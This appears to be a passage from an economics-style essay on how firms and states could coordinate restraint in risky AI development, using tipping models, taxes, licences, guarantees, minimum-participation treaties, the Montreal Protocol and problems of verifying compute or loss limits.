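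Laboratories could remove both causes by publishing every capability finding immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added to their shared frontier. In Gan's model, this slows them to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, laboratories would probably publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

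### Bans and licences

The hockey players in Schelling's example got a helmet rule in 1979, when the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players and let existing players choose. Nobody could rush into the league to avoid wearing a helmet, but a similar exemption for existing AI systems would reward firms that hurried to adopt before the deadline.

If firms can evade a ban, it works like a charge, τ, equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a fine of 20 and a 10% chance, τ is 2, and the critical share in the worked example is 67%. But evaders and foreign competitors still put pressure on firms that obey. If a share *z* adopts regardless of the law, the boldest of the other firms also break it once 10*z* exceeds 2 + τ. That threshold is 40% with a fine of 20 and 30% with a fine of 10. Each new evader adds to the pressure, so adoption spreads through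 the whole group. The chance of getting caught may also fall as inspectors have more firms to pursue.

A fully enforced ban does not have to cover everyone. If it stops just over 40% of the actors in the example from adopting, the rest eventually hold back too, because pressure from rivals never gets strong enough to keep the most cautious of them adopting. A regulator that licenses only 15% of the actors needs little enforcement, because the penalty for lagging is then 1.5 and even the boldest unlicensed actor prefers to hold back. Once licences cover more than 20%, some unlicensed actors will want to adopt.

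A licence can also impose conditions, but firms may offset them. In Gan's model, requiring each laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The laboratories respond by spending all their remaining computing power on capability research. A common speed limit that delays arrival by up to 12 months does better, with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

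Lifting a ban is risky because the ban may have hidden how close the group was to tipping. If a better product has raised the gain from adopting above 4, firms will abandon restraint as soon as the ban ends. A fixed end date increases the risk, since every firm can expect its rivals to be ready on the same day.

### Going slowly while the danger is unknown

Governments may have to decide how to regulate a technology before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that every sector of the economy can use. In its example, society initially believes there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. If no disaster occurs, that estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. If one does, half the sectors already using the technology cannot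 stop.

The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt first and the others later. With the paper's illustrative numbers, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points above the old one's, and almost 60 if it is 1.8 points above. When the possible damage is large, adoption should be slower if growth is faster, because a more capable technology does more harm if people misuse it. Delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

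Without a tax, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's tax charges them for the rest. It equals the current yearly chance of disaster, times the chance that the sector cannot stop, times the value of the lasting harm to others. If a disaster in a sector would do yearly damage worth four times output, half of it to the firm itself, the tax at the lower growth rate would be 71% of output at first, 30% after 20 years and 12% after 40.

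A uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation and adopt it early, although society would do better if the company waited. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that governments could bar the most dangerous sectors from adopting the technology until the risk looks low enough and let the others choose freely.

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may discover some harms only by using the technology. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 35% chance that the technology is harmful and does damage of 4. Adopting everywhere for one period loses 0.4 on average, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. If next period counts for 90% as much as this one, the 65% chance of a safe technology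 that brings a benefit of 1 next period is worth 0.585 now. This is more than the 0.4 loss, so the trial is worthwhile. If society could not stop afterwards, it would do better not to adopt.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, not extinction. If the risk is catastrophic, the evidence from a trial could come too late.

Neither model includes pressure from rivals, which can make adoption hard to reverse even when every firm is technically able to stop. In the worked example, a trial can be safely reversed only while it covers less than a third of the actors. Beyond that, the other actors start adopting too, and ending the trial requires imposing a charge.

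### Moving a few actors

A policy can sometimes change a whole group's behavior by changing what a few members do. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) call those few a tipping set if, once they change, everyone else's best choice is to follow.

Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, give an example with three airlines that pass luggage to each other. Each of the first two would pay 85 to inspect its own bags. If nobody else inspects, inspection is worth only 63 to either of them, because a bomb may still arrive from another airline. The third airline is the most likely source of a bomb. If the government makes it inspect, inspection becomes worth at least 90 to each of the other two, and both start inspecting. They then pay 85 each instead of facing expected losses of 433 each, and the third airline pays 200 instead of losing 352. Likewise, an AI developer has little reason to guard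 a dangerous model if thieves can easily steal an equally capable one from a rival.

The best targets for a small tipping set are the actors whose choices affect others most, who may not be the most eager to adopt. The smallest tipping set is not always the cheapest to persuade, although Heal and Kunreuther argue that it is. In their example, persuading the third airline costs 38. If inspection cost the first two only 80 each, persuading both would cost 34 in total, and the third would then break even by joining them.

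Acting early matters as much as choosing the right targets. Suppose the worked example has 30 firms and the 12 boldest have adopted. Adoption grows from this 40% share, but if three of the 12 withdraw before the others respond, the share drops to 30% and adoption collapses. The three with the least to gain would need payments of about 1.8 in total for one period. Once all 30 have adopted, 21 must stop together to bring the share down to 30%. The 21 most cautious would need payments of about 113 in total if each expected to be the only one stopping.

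Some targeted players need a permanent incentive. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, ten players choose between a safe reward and a joint project that pays each member the number of others who have joined. The safe reward is 0.91 for player 1, 1.82 for player 2 and so on up to 9.1 for player 10. If player 10 joins, player 1 gains by joining too, then player 2, until everyone is in. But player 10 then earns only 9, less than its safe reward, so it would rather leave. Keeping it in takes a continuing payment of just over 0.1. If the payment stops, player 10 leaves and the others follow one by one. A leading AI developer could be in the same position if it loses slightly more than it gains from joint restraint.

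Targeting fails when adoption is a strategic substitute. Heal and Kunreuther show that tipping does not occur in vaccination, because each vaccinated person gives others less reason to get vaccinated. If one laboratory's withdrawal makes the market more profitable for the rest, paying it to withdraw may attract a replacement.

### A guarantee against being left alone

Persuading 21 firms is expensive because each fears being the only one to stop. Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, studied a way to remove that fear. Park (2003) explains in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities* that a government promises to compensate people who adopt a useful product if too few others do. This makes adopting safe, so enough people adopt and the government pays nothing.

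Dybvig and Spatt also consider cases in which people benefit others by not acting, and a similar promise could protect firms that hold back. Suppose the government in the worked example covers any loss above 1.9 that a firm suffers by holding back. The boldest firm gets −2 by adopting and at worst −1.9 by holding back, so it holds back. The others have even more reason to, since adopting is worse for them. Because every firm holds back, none falls behind and the government pays no compensation. The guarantee works even if every firm has already adopted, because each can stop safely without waiting for the others.

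Firms must believe that the government would pay if the plan failed. If 18 of the 30 firms adopted anyway, the other 12 could claim 4.1 each, or about 49 in total. The government also has to check that the firms making claims have not adopted.

The guarantee is free only if the government knows roughly what firms want. If risk costs ranged from 0 to 12, five of the 30 firms would adopt regardless of what the others did. A government that covered all losses would pay the other 25 a total of about 42 every period. That expense might still be worthwhile, since all 30 would adopt without the guarantee.

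For cases where preferences are uncertain, Park proposes charging a fee to everyone who joins and dividing a fixed prize among them. Each member's share is larger when fewer people join, and the organizer can set the fee and prize to break even on average. A fund that rewards firms for not adopting risky AI could similarly pay each firm the most when few others hold back.

These schemes can cover lost business but not conquest or extinction. Between states, the nearest equivalent is a promise of military protection, such as the United States' promise to defend Japan.

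### When publicity backfires

Taxes and licences also produce records of who has adopted, and publishing these can encourage more firms to adopt. Correcting Italian firms' low estimates of how many others had adopted robots had this effect. Suppose 40% of the actors in the worked example have adopted but everyone believes the share is 25%. Only 12.5% would want to adopt next period, and adoption would begin to die out. If a regulator publishes the true figure, 50% adopt next period and the group tips towards adoption.

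Publishing the share of firms that have adopted risky AI encourages restraint when firms overestimate that share. If a regulator published only reassuring figures, firms would soon learn to infer high adoption when it published nothing.

Warnings about risk may change which policies people support more than whether they adopt AI. Parents who read that AI could harm learning were more likely to prefer that no student used it, yet in the main experiment they would still pay almost as much for their own child's subscription. In the worked example, a report that raised every firm's estimate of its private risk cost by 1 would not end universal adoption, because that takes an increase of more than 4. But each firm's estimate of its own payoff under universal adoption would fall by 1, which would give it more reason to support a tax or ban that applied to every firm.

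## Agreements that bind only when enough others join

A government can make one rule for all its own firms, but rival states have to agree on rules with each other, and so do AI developers. Whoever holds back first risks doing so alone. A minimum participation rule removes that risk because actors sign one at a time, but the agreement binds nobody until a stated share has signed.

Suppose everyone in the many-actor example has adopted, so each actor gets 2 − *h*, which is between −6 and −2. An actor that signs keeps adopting until membership reaches the minimum, so it loses nothing by signing early. Whether it gains after that depends on whether nonsigners also stop adopting.

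### How many have to sign

If a share *m* signs and holds back while everyone else keeps adopting, the adoption share is 1 − *m*. An outsider continues as long as

2 + 10(1 − *m*) > *h*.

If the members are a random sample, the outsiders still include some of the most cautious actors, whose *h* is 8. They stop once *m* is above 40%, because 12 − 10*m* is then less than 8. When they stop, the adoption share falls, so slightly bolder outsiders stop too, and adoption keeps falling.

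If the members are instead the most cautious actors, the most cautious outsider has an *h* of only 8 − 4*m*. It stops when 12 − 10*m* is less than 8 − 4*m*, which requires *m* above two thirds. Adoption doesn't fall below the critical share of one third until then.

The table shows the adoption share after half of the actors sign.

| Period | A random half signs | The most cautious half signs |
|---|---|---|
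| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% |

Pledges from actors who are already cautious achieve the least, because these actors would have been the first to stop anyway. Once they have signed, everyone outside the agreement is an actor that adopts even when few others do. Such pledges also do little to prevent adoption when nobody has adopted yet. If the gain from adopting rises from 2 to 4.4, binding the boldest 10% prevents adoption from starting, whereas adoption still spreads to the other 60% if the most cautious 40% are bound instead.

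A minimum that is too low makes signing dangerous. If a random 30% sign and the agreement takes effect, the other 70% keep adopting and each member gets −7, which is worse than anyone gets under universal adoption. A minimum just above two thirds is safe whoever signs. If the most cautious 75% sign, each loses 2.5 in the first period, 1.25 in the second and nothing afterwards, compared with 3 to 6 in every period if everyone adopts. But a higher minimum makes it easier for a few actors to block the agreement by refusing to sign.

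Under the rule, no one needs to fear holding back alone, but each may still be tempted to adopt while others hold back. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, also took effect only after enough countries had ratified it. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) finds that this condition did little to change countries' behavior, because cutting emissions was costly and a country that stayed out still benefited from others' cuts.

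### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Under the original text (HMSO, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990), the treaty would take effect on January 1, 1989, if it had at least eleven members that together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The consumption requirement prevented a group of small countries that used few CFCs from bringing the treaty into force by themselves.

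The United States ratified in April 1988 and Japan in September. On December 16, seven members of the European Economic Community and the Community itself ratified together. Under a minimum participation rule within the treaty, the Community's members could meet their consumption limits jointly only if all of them joined. By the starting date, 29 states and the Community had ratified.

Members first had to keep CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. A two-thirds majority representing at least half of members' consumption could tighten this schedule for everyone. They soon tightened it, requiring richer members to end consumption by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. According to Dugoua (2021), CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade.

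The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. Within a year of its taking effect, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members. They were later to ban imports of products containing CFCs, and had to consider banning products made using CFCs. Members also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members. A country that stayed out could still trade if it proved it was meeting the same limits.

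Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that this grace period made the agreement unstable. A country that built CFC factories during the delay, for example, would have more to lose when its own cuts began.

In 1990, members of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) agreed that rich countries would pay poorer ones' costs of complying, through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. In the amended text, they acknowledged that poorer members' ability to comply would depend on this money and on access to new technology.

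### Did the trade limits create a tipping point?

Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions can turn joining a treaty into a coordination game even when the underlying problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Every country would like others to cut CFCs while it keeps using them. But if members refuse to trade with outsiders, a country prefers to join once enough others have.

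Suppose a country that stays out of a treaty saves 3 units in compliance costs but loses 10 units multiplied by members' share of the world market. It then joins once that share passes 30%. A treaty that takes effect only when members make up two thirds of the market starts well above this threshold. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the same process in the refrigerant market, where the share open to outsiders shrank as countries joined, until those outside had little choice but to join.

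Some of the history supports this account. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that the threat worked. Members never had to impose the sanctions on countries that stayed out. A credible threat would explain this, but so would countries having joined for other reasons.

Countries also had other reasons to join. Barrett notes that ozone loss harmed every country, that replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and that the companies making CFCs were in the best position to sell the replacements. India, which had planned to expand its CFC production, initially resisted joining. India and China joined only after members agreed to set up the fund, so the payments could explain their timing just as well as the trade limits do.

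The dates on which countries joined don't settle the question either. The Community's members ratified together because they had decided to, not in response to one another. In the model in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016), the benefits of membership also grow over time, so countries that ignored each other could still join one after another. The trade limits gave countries a clear reason to follow each other, but the record doesn't show how many would have stayed out without those limits.

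Sanctions deter only if members would impose them. Montreal's members had a reason to impose its import ban, because the ban stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Barrett warns that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve most, because deterring countries that are strongly tempted not to cooperate takes a heavy penalty, which also hurts the countries imposing it. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows that full cooperation can fail among only three countries on some problems and last among 200 on others.

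### What AI has in place of CFC substitutes

The nearest equivalent to Montreal's trade limits would be for members to deny outsiders advanced chips, cloud computing and access to their markets. This would be a serious threat to a country that imports all its chips, but a weaker one to China, which makes some of its own. Members would lose sales if they carried out the threat, and the United States has already loosened its controls on chip exports. But as with Montreal, members would have a reason to follow through, because the restrictions would keep dangerous development from moving abroad.

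AI has no good equivalent of the CFC substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but the ability that makes an AI system dangerous is often the one its buyers want, such as finding flaws in software. In 2026 Anthropic released a model that passes risky requests to a weaker model. This design keeps much of the commercial value, but it would not satisfy a military that wants the hacking ability.

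Montreal's payments are easier to copy. Besides the guaranteed access to models described earlier, members could offer cheap computing power or help with security to countries that give up frontier projects. These offers might persuade a country that mainly wants AI's economic benefits, but not one that wants to win a race.

### Conditional pledges and assurance contracts

Actors can also make conditional pledges without a treaty, by promising to hold back if others do. Barrett describes several that failed to persuade others. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did, but they refused and the Community dropped the plan. Before Kyoto, European officials offered to cut emissions by 15% if other rich countries matched them, and eventually agreed to cut 8%. Such offers can work in an assurance game but are much less useful when others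 prefer not to hold back at all.

Even compatible pledges may never take effect if everyone waits for someone else to start. An assurance contract solves this by putting all the pledges into force together once enough people have signed. Suppose five developers will hold back if at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 others do, respectively. If all five sign, each is joined by four others, which meets every condition, so all five hold back.

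If one of the two most demanding developers refuses, the other has only three partners and drops out. The developer that needs three partners then has only two, so it drops out too, and the remaining pledges fail in the same way. The economist Alexander Tabarrok has proposed paying signers a small bonus if a contract fails, so that even people who expect it to fail have a reason to sign.

A pledge can also depend on a model's capabilities instead of on what rivals do. A company might promise to stop if a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, points out that these pledges rely on accurate tests of what AI can do.

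### Unknown danger and hidden departures

Contracts become harder to sustain when nobody knows how much restraint is enough to prevent a disaster, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments on uncertain thresholds. Suppose each of five developers gains 7 by building a risky system and would lose 20 in a disaster. Three have agreed to hold back while the other two build.

If the number of builders needed to cause the disaster is equally likely to be anything from one to five, one more builder raises the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. Leaving the agreement then carries an expected loss of 4, which is less than the gain of 7.

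The agreement can still hold if it ends when anyone leaves. The other two members would then build as well, so a departure would raise the chance of disaster from 40% to 100%. The expected loss from leaving is now 12, more than 7. The threat is believable because, without the agreement, each member would rather build.

This works only if the others can see that a member has left. If they notice with probability *p*, the expected loss from leaving is 4 + 8*p*, so members stay only if *p* is above 37.5%. The others must also notice quickly, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model even certain detection can come too late to prevent cheating.

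### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement on AI could limit chips, training runs, the use of models inside a company, or their release to the public, but each of these limits would leave a different gap.

| What inspectors check | Evidence they could use | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, power use, visits to data centers | Smuggled chips, and what known chips are computing |
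| Training runs | Computer logs and saved copies of a model | Runs at undeclared sites, and more efficient methods |
| Internal models | Access for evaluators working inside the company | Models and uses that the company hides from them |
| Deployment | Public products and sales to customers | Anything the company uses only internally |

Chips are easiest to count when developers need many of them. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 400 trillion useful operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations occupies about 32,000 of them for three months. A run of 10^24 operations over the same period needs only about 320, which would fit in an ordinary commercial data center.

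In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. A limit this low leaves less room for dangerous models, but inspectors would have to find far more sites, including many that do harmless work.

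The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the declared training and check that the results match. This could expose a false account of training on monitored chips, but it could not detect training on chips that inspectors don't know about.

Checking public releases is simple but can miss the most capable models. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. An agreement that covered only releases would still have allowed Anthropic to build that model and use it for research.

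Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit would check these figures.

One such evaluator, METR, has already examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Rivals therefore have to trust METR's judgment without seeing the reasons for it, and METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

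The members of an agreement could reduce this problem by asking evaluators a narrow question, such as whether a company has exceeded a limit. The evaluators could then announce the answer without revealing how the company trains its models. But the members would first have to agree on what to measure.

### Why a limit on computing power is not enough

A limit on computing power is attractive because inspectors can count chips. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed figures that make such a limit look much less reliable. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers only models trained with more than that, so an agreement with the same threshold would have allowed most of that year's Claude models.

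In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued that these figures are bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters too small to be monitored may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish's statement covers most Claude models, not all, and that the strongest may have used more compute. A limit of 10^26 might therefore still restrain the leading models, but probably not for long.

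Better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared small models trained with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 model with about one forty-fourth of the computing power. A limit on computing power meant to hold capability constant over that period would have had to fall by nearly half every year. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, so the rate for frontier models may differ.

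In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers instead adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means a better model. Developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss would also capture improvements in data and model design.

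Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which it learns from rewards. The figures for four OpenAI models come from Kaplan's paper, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the capability index is Anthropic's own.

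| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet scores 12 points below o3. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

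A limit on loss could also change how companies develop AI. Kaplan warns that it would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. As Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

Companies could manipulate the measure too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would do badly at predicting ordinary text, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, preferably as part of a larger set of rules.

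Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these than just one. However, rivals would have to agree on how to run each test and what result should trigger a pause, and they would have more to dispute with every added measure. Limits on chips would still be useful as a backstop, because they make secret projects slower and easier to find.

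### Competition law

Agreements between companies may also be illegal. US and European competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and good intentions are not a complete defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court would not accept that competition itself was harmful.

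European regulators have treated two such agreements differently. In 1999 the European Commission allowed the makers of nearly all of Europe's washing machines to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. A narrow agreement to withhold one dangerous AI capability would more closely resemble the washing machine case. A general limit on AI progress would be harder to defend, because it could also stop companies from competing to make safer or more useful products.

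A minimum participation rule can increase legal risk. An agreement that covers most of the industry is more likely to stop a race, but it also looks more like a cartel. Companies can reduce this risk by setting limits separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. But if they make no promises to each other, each still has to worry about holding back alone.

Governments can remove the conflict by imposing the limit themselves. In the United States, companies may lobby together for such a law, and the Defense Production Act lets the president approve some voluntary agreements and protect their members from antitrust claims. The White House Accord sets no limit on the speed of development, so it was not a test of how far such protection could go.

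### Newcomers outside the agreement

Even an agreement that includes every current developer can fail if new ones appear. Suppose five developers with risk costs of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 are all holding back under an agreement that any of them may leave. As in the worked example, a developer gains 2 by adopting and loses 10 times the adoption share by holding back.

If one newcomer adopts, one in six (17%) have adopted, and no member leaves the agreement. If two newcomers adopt, the share is two in seven (29%), and the boldest member gains by adopting too. That raises the share to 43%, which leads the next two members to adopt. The share is then 71%, so the last two also adopt and the agreement ends.

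When members hold back, newcomers may enter the market, because customers whose needs the members don't meet will look elsewhere. More efficient training makes it cheaper for newcomers to serve those customers. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that joined late generally had to comply immediately with all the limits then in force, so it could not gain extra years of production by waiting. An AI agreement could treat newcomers the same way and deny chips and cloud computing to those that refused to join.

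Open-weight models are harder to keep out than shipments of refrigerators, because customs officers cannot stop people from copying a model that is already on the internet. Members would have to prevent its release, which requires the cooperation of the country where its developer works.
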